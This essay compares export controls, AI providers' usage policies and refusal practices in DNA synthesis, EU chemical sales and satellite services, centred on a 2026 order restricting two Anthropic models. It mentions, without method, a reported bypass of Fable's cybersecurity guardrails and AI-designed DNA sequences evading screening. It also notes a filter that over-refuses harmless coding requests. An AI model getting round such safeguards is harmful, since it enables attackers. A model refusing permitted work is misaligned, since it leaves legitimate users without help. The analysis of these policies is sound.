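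Microsoft could do this because the services ran on its own computers. It said it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's data, so it needed the press report to know where to look. Anthropic could not do the same with the models it supplied to the Pentagon. Michael's fear that a supplier might switch off a military system was therefore mistaken about Claude Gov but reasonable about cloud services in general, including the cloud arrangement that OpenAI presented as a safeguard.

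Microsoft kept providing other services to Israel, including cybersecurity. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's cloud within days of the August article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's. The surveillance therefore probably continued after Microsoft stopped storing the calls.

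## How export controls compare with company policies

Microsoft decided for itself which services to withdraw from a foreign military. The US government can make such decisions for every American seller through export controls, which require a licence before specified technology goes to foreign places or persons. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system for dual-use goods, software and technical knowledge. Congress gave the bureau most of its current powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In June 2026 the department used those powers on two AI models, and their provider switched both off worldwide.

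### Lists, licences and warning signs

An exporter starts with the control list, which gives each kind of sensitive item a classification number. The number and the destination usually determine whether the exporter needs a licence. A company may be able to ship an advanced machine tool to Canada without a licence but need one to ship it to China. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications along with Commerce, and officials can attach conditions to an approval.

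Most ordinary products are not on export control lists, but catch-all rules still cover them if the exporter knows that the buyer plans a forbidden end use, such as making missiles, or is a forbidden end user, such as a military intelligence agency in certain countries. For example, a laboratory pump that may need no licence when it is going to a university needs one if the exporter knows that it will end up in a nerve agent plant.

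In these rules, "knows" also covers an exporter who is aware of a high probability or who deliberately avoids finding out. BIS publishes a list of "red flags", such as a buyer who won't say what the product is for or who turns down the usual installation and training. One of its examples is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. An exporter who notices a red flag must look into it and, if the doubt remains, should either drop the sale or take the matter to BIS.

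Export law therefore already makes private sellers judge their customers. When Anthropic considers whether a security firm mainly serves intelligence agencies, it makes the kind of judgment pump makers have had to make for decades. This weakens the claim that only a public body may judge buyers. But Anthropic writes its own standard, while a pump maker applies one written by the government and can ask BIS when it is unsure.

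Under the US "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A chip designer in California may need a licence before letting a Chinese engineer on a work visa read certain plans, but wouldn't need one if the engineer had a green card.

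Public export rules can take years to write, particularly when allies write them together. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to cover tools for building and running "intrusion software". Security researchers feared that the first American draft, in 2015, would require them to get a licence before telling a foreign colleague about a flaw. Officials shelved it and negotiated exemptions for disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. The US rule, which took effect in 2022, lets companies export most such tools to most countries without a licence, with tighter limits for buyers in countries such as China and Russia. Like an overcautious filter, the original wording covered legitimate work, and public comment helped to correct it.

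BIS can also act much faster by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which privately tells the company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often as a step towards a public rule.

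### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to trusted partners on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, and the government learned of this. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order covered foreign citizens living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

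Anthropic switched both models off for everybody, including Americans, because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Blocking foreign internet addresses would still have let a Canadian citizen in Seattle use the models. An order based on location would probably have been easier to follow, since Anthropic already refuses service in some regions.

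The order's legal basis was the risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specifics, and the company had received only spoken evidence of a narrow weakness. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, however, said that the weakness was serious, that a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to get around Fable's guardrails, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

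In tests Anthropic then ran, several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, could do what Fable had done in Amazon's report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. If Anthropic's tests were right, switching off Fable prevented almost none of the harm this weakness could cause, because an attacker could have used another model. But Anthropic had a great deal of revenue at stake, and the government may have worried about what else the weakness would allow. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. He did not describe that evaluation.

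On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, along with certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access the next day. According to his summary, quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity.

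Anthropic's own list of commitments was longer. It promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and offered staff and computing power for joint research. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so an order about foreign intelligence services has led to more refusals for American programmers.

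Customers had no part in the negotiations. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to find every internal tool that called the models and disable or reroute it. Businesses could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available, but some first had to check whether their commitments to their own clients allowed the change. Spencer Fane points out that many contracts do not address an 18-day suspension. They typically give credits for short outages and may allow termination for very long ones.

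The order also gave foreign customers reason to worry. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) notes that Canada's government had received access to Mythos only that month. Some Canadians took the order as a warning about relying on American technology. The legal scholar Théodore Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not read it as a deliberate "kill switch" against allies. He seems right about the motive, since the order cut off Americans too. But allied customers learned that a letter to one company in California could interrupt their service within hours.

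### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The first, a section of the 2018 Act, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second, a BIS regulation on military intelligence users in specific countries, allows "is informed" letters when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach those users. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the concern some factual basis, but writes that nobody had used these grounds before to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

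It is also unclear what Anthropic would have been exporting. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), its outputs, and access to the running model.

Export law applies most naturally to model weights, since anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Claude, so controlling them would affect the company's foreign employees and hardly any users. Those employees could include the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

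An output could also count as controlled technology, because the regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If Claude wrote part of a controlled intrusion tool for someone in Moscow, its answer might qualify. However, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that the letter applied to the models themselves and did not identify any outputs or controlled items.

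In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. This suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

Commerce could reply that a customer can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. This answer is good for users inside the country but less helpful for users abroad, because sending them a copy of the program would be an export. For those users, Anthropic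 has to rely instead on the argument that they never receive a copy.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5 and sued the government over the order on 23 June. It claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order exceeded the powers Congress had granted, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so a ruling was no longer urgent.

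### Rules on model weights and remote chips

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration put some model weights on the control list. Its AI Diffusion Rule created a classification for the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and left out openly published weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. But BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the entry for weights, only on 19 November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

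The control list has no entry specifically for model weights. A company that sent secret weights to a foreign military intelligence agency could still violate a catch-all rule, and BIS could restrict exports of a particular model by letter. Openly published weights generally fall outside the regulations, so export controls are about as weak as usage policies against an attacker who downloads an open-weight model.

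The same November rule introduced controls on remote access to chips. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. The threshold is 12 million units of a BIS measure of processing performance, equal to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which score about 15,800 each.

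The rule requires chip sellers to consider the data centre buying the chips, the customers it serves and those customers' owners. It took effect on publication, and BIS will accept comments until January 2027. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule does not settle whether a foreign customer who only queries a model is receiving an export.

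### Company rules on region and ownership

One of Anthropic's own rules closely resembles an export control. The company refuses service in regions it does not support, including China, and since September 2025 it has also excluded companies elsewhere whose controlling owners are in those regions. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* called this the first such policy from a major American AI company. The text in force since 12 November 2026 covers any entity incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region. It also covers any entity that people or organisations there control or majority-own, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Anthropic described the new wording as a clarification. The example in the 2025 announcement was majority ownership by companies, so the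 explicit mention of people at least removes doubt about whether individual owners count.

If a Shanghai publisher owns 60% of a translation agency in Munich, US law generally allows a US company to sell the agency an ordinary chatbot subscription, but Anthropic's rule forbids the sale, whatever the agency wants to translate. The rule adds less for Iran and North Korea, because US sanctions already forbid most business with them.

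Anthropic justified its policy in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* by saying that companies under such control could use its models to advance their own AI development through distillation and to compete with technology companies in the United States and allied countries. The concern about distillation applies well to a large Chinese AI laboratory with a subsidiary in Singapore, but hardly to a translation agency. Restricting sales to limit competition is industrial policy, which governments normally decide, and it also favours Anthropic.

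The November chip rule uses an ownership test similar to Anthropic's, so federal law now partly matches a restriction the company had already adopted. The rule is narrower because it applies only to computing power above a published threshold, while Anthropic's policy applies to accounts of any size.

For individuals, Anthropic's rule is milder than the June order was. It depends on where people and companies are, so a Chinese citizen living in Paris can use Claude. The June order would have cut that person off because of their citizenship. Basing the rule on location also makes Anthropic less likely to violate laws against nationality discrimination.

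OpenAI also restricts its products by location. In September 2025 Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* reported that ChatGPT was unavailable in China and said Anthropic's ownership test went a step further. The Munich agency could then probably have bought ChatGPT instead. OpenAI's new approval requirement for platforms that pass on direct access to its models could stop users in unsupported countries from using a reseller's account to avoid detection. Approved platforms must look into suspected violations.

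### The two systems compared

Public export rules and letters to individual companies have the same legal basis, but they work so differently that the comparison needs a separate column for each.

| | Public export rules | "Is informed" letter | Company policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | BIS, usually with other departments | Commerce, with no required sign-off from other departments | The provider |
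| Information used | Intelligence, industry comments, licence applications | Intelligence, government tests, private reports | Model tests, usage data, applicants' documents |
| Whom it reaches | Everyone who exports the item | One company and, in June, all its users of two models | The provider's own customers |
| Speed | Months or years, though some take effect on publication | Hours | Hours for a filter, weeks for a policy change |
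| Published reasons | Usually | None in June, though Bloomberg published the letter | For general rules, but often not for individual decisions |
| Appeal | Within Commerce if it refuses a licence | No procedure in the June letters | Sometimes, within the company |
| Penalties | Fines and up to 20 years in prison | The same | Loss of access |
| Coordination with allies | Often, through groups such as Wassenaar | None reported in June | None required |

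The penalties help to explain why Anthropic cut off Americans as well. A seller can go to prison for breaking an export control but loses only some revenue by refusing too many lawful customers. When it is unclear whom the control covers, the safest course is to refuse everyone it might cover. A provider enforcing its own policy does not face the threat of prison, so it can make exceptions.

Neither export controls nor company policies get rid of substitutes. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, the columnist William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, writes that dangerous technology reaches an adversary if officials control too little. Controlling too much cuts the revenue that funds the next generation of products and pushes buyers towards foreign alternatives, as happened with night vision equipment and communications satellites. A provider deciding how far to tighten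 its filters faces nearly the same choice. Reinsch expects some leakage from export controls either way, because sellers and officials don't check customers well enough and criminals divert shipments.

### Whether the government was more predictable or accountable

The June order was less predictable than an ordinary change to a usage policy. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing" of models, but ten days later Anthropic needed a licence. It had no published criteria to plan around, and the government reportedly did not intend to control other models with similar abilities. By contrast, Anthropic gave customers five weeks to prepare for its November policy. Providers sometimes change a filter overnight, but the June order took away both models entirely.

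The withdrawal made a future order no easier to foresee. Lutnick reserved the right to impose the requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

The government was somewhat more accountable than Anthropic. Within six days, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking for his legal authority, his evidence and his criteria for restoring access. The letter also asked whether models that remained unrestricted had the same capability. Kessler then had to answer questions at a public hearing. A freelance tester whom Anthropic rejects has no comparable way to make the company's managers explain their decision.

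But the hearing produced few reasons for the order. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it and said no review was required. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. The courts offer only limited help, because the 2018 Act bars challenges to export decisions on the usual ground that an agency acted arbitrarily. A challenger has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

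Commerce could also be suspected of acting out of hostility to Anthropic, because the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk in March and Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. This doesn't prove hostility, and Commerce's quick withdrawal of the controls is evidence against it. But published criteria and a review by other departments would have made the suspicion easier to dismiss. A company can instead be suspected of protecting its revenue, as Anthropic could be when it judged that Fable was safe enough to keep selling.

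For that reason, the best defence of the order is that a provider should not make the final decision about its own safeguards. If Sacks's account is accurate, officials first asked Anthropic for a repair and used the order only after it refused. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. So the two sides disagree more about how the state should use this power than about whether it should have it.

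Commerce could have used export controls more narrowly, for instance by asking for a temporary block on only Fable's cybersecurity help while government scientists tested the safeguards. Translators and accountants could then have kept using Fable. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States lacks both a standard process for judging such risks and proportionate remedies for them. A statute could supply both, requiring officials to give written reasons within days and ending each order automatically unless they renewed it.

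A public export rule with defined terms and a comment period is currently more predictable and accountable than a company's policy. A private government letter imposing export controls is no more predictable than a company's policy, and Congress and the courts can examine it only after it has harmed customers. If a government regulates AI mostly through such letters, people have little reason to prefer its control to a company's discretion.

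Private pressure from the government also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a refusal. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers", though OpenAI itself chooses who can use its strongest cybersecurity tools. Such cooperation is voluntary under the executive order, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has tools to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the order's pathway. A business left out of the GPT-5.6 launch could not easily tell whether OpenAI or the government had excluded it, or which of them to ask for a reason.

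## Refusal by sellers of DNA, chemicals and satellite services

Companies that make synthetic DNA have turned away some lawful customers for about twenty years, and governments have spent much of that time deciding whether to require such refusals. European Union law sets out how sellers of certain chemicals should judge a buyer. Satellite companies have had far fewer published rules to guide them when refusing wartime customers.

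### Who can buy synthetic DNA

Biologists can order a gene by sending its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it. Most orders are for ordinary research, but a few sequences come from dangerous viruses or code for a toxin. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how some companies began screening orders voluntarily in the early 2000s, around the time scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. In 2006 a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to order a short, nearly harmless fragment of smallpox DNA, which was sent to a house in London. His story revealed that many companies did not check their orders.

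Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. By a commonly cited estimate, its members handle about 80% of the world's DNA synthesis. Members use software to compare each order with a shared database of regulated pathogens and with public gene databases. If the software finds a worrying match, a human expert decides whether to accept the order, ask for more information or reject it. Members also check each customer's name against government lists and ask anyone ordering a regulated sequence what it is for.

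Members supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to genuine government, university, non-profit or industrial laboratories, so a skilled hobbyist can't buy it from them even where the law would allow the sale. Freelance security testers can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access for the same reason. In both cases, the seller wants an institution it can check.

Voluntary standards could easily have settled on the cheapest option. In 2009 two of the largest DNA manufacturers proposed a fully automatic check, which was faster but less thorough because no expert reviewed the matches. They dropped the idea within months after criticism, and both then helped found the consortium, whose rules require human review.

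### From voluntary guidance to a funding condition

In 2010 the US government published voluntary guidance that largely followed what the industry was already doing. Some commenters wanted refused customers to be able to appeal. Officials declined, saying that companies already reserved the right to deny orders for many reasons.

The first guidance focused on pathogens and toxins that the law already regulated. A 2023 revision added harmful sequences from unregulated organisms. Epstein and colleagues note that such restrictions can look illogical, because a laboratory may be free to own a microbe but unable to buy its DNA. The best reply is that official lists lag behind biological knowledge, and a harmful sequence is just as dangerous when its source is not listed.

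Since 2024 the US government has tried to use its research funding to enforce screening. A framework issued that year required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that declared they screened. In May 2025, days after this main requirement was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace the framework. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

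According to the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the new policy requires federally funded researchers to buy from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) with a system verified by NIST, the US standards agency. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

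The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. They account for an estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026). Bills in both houses of Congress would cover the whole market, but they will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes the British and European rules.

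| | Whom it covers | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy | Buyers with federal life sciences funding, and their suppliers | Loss of funding, and up to five years' ineligibility | In full force from October 2027 |
| US Senate bill | Everyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesisers in the US | Would be set by law | Before Congress since January 2026 |
| UK guidance | All sellers and users | None | Published October 2024 |
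| EU Biotech Act | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Up to 5% of yearly global revenue | Proposed; adoption expected in 2027 |

### How well DNA screening has worked

Published tests suggest that voluntary screening missed a lot. Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 companies were willing to fill disguised test orders related to a regulated influenza virus. Twelve of the companies belonged to the consortium. It replied that its members had screened correctly and that the test was misleading because the sellers knew the orders were connected with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

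This reply has some force, since a seller may reasonably send a reputable laboratory something it would refuse to send a stranger. But the total of 36 doesn't separate companies that noticed the risk and trusted the customer from those that missed it.

AI has made screening DNA orders harder. In October 2025, a team that included Microsoft and two DNA manufacturers showed that sequences designed with AI could get past some screening tools. After a software update, the tools flagged 97% of these sequences.

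Kane and Parker's *Screening State of Play* (2024) found that practices varied from company to company. The researchers contacted 56 organisations, and 18 took part, 14 of which were consortium members. Careful companies were probably more willing to talk, so practices may vary more across the industry than in this sample.

Even experts can't always say which sequences a company should flag. Beal and Alexanian (2025), in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, report that an industry working group agreed on how to classify 76.4% of sequences, disagreed about 5.1%, and considered the rest too poorly studied to classify. When the classification is unclear, a cautious seller loses honest customers, while a permissive one risks a penalty if officials later take a stricter view. Beal and Alexanian want a standard that openly marks the disputed sequences, so that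 regulators don't punish sellers over them.

### Explosives precursors in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* controls chemicals that people could use to make explosives at home. Many have everyday uses. Hydrogen peroxide, for example, bleaches hair and disinfects swimming pools. Anyone can buy solutions of up to 12%. Member states may license members of the public to buy solutions of up to 35%, but not stronger ones.

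Before granting a licence, the authorities consider whether the applicant has a real need, whether a weaker product would do, how the applicant will store the chemical and any criminal record. The state therefore vets private individuals, whereas AI providers do this themselves in their verification programmes.

Businesses that need these chemicals for their work don't need a licence, so the seller has to assess them. It must check the buyer's identity, trade and intended use, and keep a record of this for 18 months. Shops can sell a second group of chemicals, including some fertilisers, to anyone, but must watch for suspicious purchases. The regulation lists warning signs, such as a customer who can't explain the intended use, wants an unusual quantity, refuses to show identification or insists on paying a large sum in cash.

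A seller who finds a purchase suspicious may refuse it, but must report it within 24 hours either way. The authorities then find out whether the suspicion was right, which makes sense because a shopkeeper who notices odd behaviour can't search the customer's garage. This is also fairer to a farmer who just answered the seller's questions badly, since investigators can clear up the doubt and the shop doesn't have to keep treating him as dangerous. Anthropic may also act on suspicion, but no statute lists the signs it should look for.

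There is little evidence on the law's results. In 2017 the European Commission concluded that an earlier version, from 2013, had reduced the amount of these chemicals on the market and that reports of suspicious purchases had increased. The increase could mean that there were more plotters or that sellers were more alert. Terrorists still made explosives at home, including for the Brussels attacks of 2016, and the 2019 law tightened the rules. The Commission has had a programme for collecting data on the new law's effects since 2020.

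### Starlink near Crimea

Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, after Russia invaded in February 2022. That September, Ukraine sent sea drones carrying explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones relied on Starlink and lost their connection near the coast.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to extend satellite coverage near Crimea. He wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". The best-known account, in Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, wrongly said that he had secretly told engineers to switch off coverage there. Musk replied that it had never been on. Isaacson accepted the correction, and the Washington Post corrected the extract it had published.

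Declining to extend a service is easier to defend than cutting off a customer in the middle of an operation. But according to Isaacson, the Ukrainians had believed that coverage reached Crimea, so the refusal affected them much as a cutoff would have. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered a shutdown over part of Ukraine during a counteroffensive in the same month. That would be more serious, but SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

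The law may not have left the Crimean decision to SpaceX. Musk later said that US sanctions barred the company from providing service in Crimea without the government's approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from the president. If he was right about the sanctions, this is a weaker example of a private veto than critics suggest. But he first attributed the decision to his own fear of escalation, and Ukraine had no procedure for challenging the decision.

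On 29 October 2022, sea drones attacked the fleet at Sevastopol anyway, so the refusal delayed an attack by weeks at most. The wider war that Musk feared did not follow. That counts somewhat against his judgement, although an earlier surprise attack might have done more damage and provoked a stronger response. In 2023 the Pentagon began paying for Starlink service in Ukraine, which gave an elected government more influence over the terms.

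### Satellite images of the Iran war

Planet Labs, a Californian company, sells satellite images to customers including major news organisations. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. On 10 March, Arana (2026) reported that Planet had extended its delay on images of the Middle East to two weeks, and that its American competitor Vantor was also delaying or blocking images. On 4 April, Planet announced that it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone indefinitely, as Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters.

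Planet had said the earlier delay was meant to stop adversaries from using its images to attack the United States and its allies. It introduced the indefinite restriction at the US government's request. In a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, Planet said the government had asked all imagery companies to withhold the images "voluntarily".

American satellite imagery companies need a federal licence, and the government can order licence holders to limit what they collect or sell. The companies therefore had good reason to agree when the government asked for a voluntary restriction. The government got the restriction without a formal order that it might have had to justify, much as it did when it asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6.

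TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* (2026) reports that news organisations expected the restriction to hamper journalists, researchers and independent analysts. They use such images to verify strikes and assess damage in places they can't safely visit. The images also let outsiders check governments' claims about a war, and in this case one of the governments fighting the war asked for their removal. That is a reason to want a published order with an end date, even if the military concern was genuine.

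Restricting satellite images works only while few companies can take them. In 2001 the US government bought exclusive rights to sharp commercial images of Afghanistan, which was practical because one company sold nearly all of them. It also used to limit how sharp American companies' images of Israel could be. KeepTrack (2026), a satellite-tracking website, notes that officials relaxed this limit after acknowledging that twelve companies in eight countries offered better pictures. If Iran's armed forces can get images from a foreign supplier, Planet's refusal affects newspapers more than it affects them. AI providers have the same difficulty, because people they refuse may be able to use open-weight models instead.

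### How a request to a model differs from an order

An order for DNA names one product and one delivery address, and the customer expects to wait for it. Suppose a DNA company gets 10,000 orders a week and flags one in 200. At half an hour each, one expert could review the 50 flagged orders in 25 hours. If an AI provider gets a million dual-use requests a day and flags the same share, reviewing the 5,000 flagged requests at the same pace would take more than 300 people working eight-hour days. Its users also expect answers within seconds.

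A DNA company can also compare an order with a database of known pathogens. AI providers have no similar database for questions, and the most useful help may be spread over dozens of answers. Checks on customers are easier to apply to AI than checks on products, and verification programmes already resemble the consortium's rules about genuine laboratories.

AI providers do have the advantage that they can keep monitoring how an approved customer uses a hosted model, whereas a DNA company loses sight of its product once it ships. A hosted model is more like Starlink in this respect, and its customers have the same reason to worry that the company will cut them off when they most need it.

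The DNA and AI businesses are also connected, because someone who gets dangerous biological advice from a model may still have to order DNA. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for mandatory DNA screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

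Such a law would suit the AI companies because another industry would do part of the work of preventing misuse, but their argument for it is good. If a reliable check stops some attackers after they have used the model, each answer mistakenly given to an attacker does less expected harm, so providers could refuse fewer biologists. Hacking has no such later check, because an attacker can use an exploit without ordering anything.

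### Whether voluntary screening led to law

For more than a decade, voluntary DNA screening mostly took the place of law. Companies that organised an early industry group in 2006 wanted sensible rules before anything went wrong, and hoped to avoid badly written ones. US officials preferred voluntary guidance because they could update it more easily than legislation and didn't need to create a regulator. A 2015 review found that most companies were following the guidance.

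Sellers that didn't screen orders weakened this arrangement. Beal and Alexanian explain that a responsible company pays for screening and may then lose customers who want faster delivery and fewer questions. Screening also became harder to afford because the price of DNA fell while experts' time stayed expensive. Malicious buyers could look for a company that would fill their order.

This competition gave the careful companies a reason to ask for regulation, since a law would make their competitors pay for screening too. Major American manufacturers have endorsed legislation covering the whole US market, according to NTI. But Mehta and Hopkins warn that large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones and could use the rules to protect their position.

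Partial rules can also help malicious buyers. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want to make it hard for such buyers to tell which companies might let an order through. The government's new list of approved suppliers will help honest researchers, but it will also indicate which companies may not screen. Requiring every seller to screen would largely remove this problem.

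Voluntary screening led towards law, but slowly. The 2026 policy includes the consortium's checks on sequences and customers and its eight-year records. It came 17 years after the consortium was founded and still covers only buyers with federal funding. The explosives rules avoided much of the undercutting because a shop that ignores them breaks the law. With the Iran images, a voluntary refusal took the place of a formal order.

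Strict AI providers also lose customers to lenient ones, so they too may come to prefer binding rules. However, the US government requires researchers it funds to buy from DNA companies that screen, while its draft procurement clause would stop AI suppliers from applying their own restrictions. Legislation that requires every DNA company to check future orders would also work less well for AI, because a law can't add checks to open-weight models that people have already downloaded.
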